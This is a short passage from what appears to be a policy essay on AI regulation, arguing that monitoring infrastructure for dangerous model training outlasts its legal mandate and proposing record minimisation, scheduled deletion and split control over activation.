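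Time limits also work better for orders than for infrastructure. An order to halt a model leaves little behind when it expires, but a monitoring system leaves equipment, trained staff and records of who used which AI systems and for what. A later government could use all of it again, with or without a new law. At an inheritance risk of 15 percent or more, the law should require the regulator to collect only the records it needs to detect dangerous training and to delete them on a fixed schedule. It should also split control over switching on the equipment between at least two institutions.
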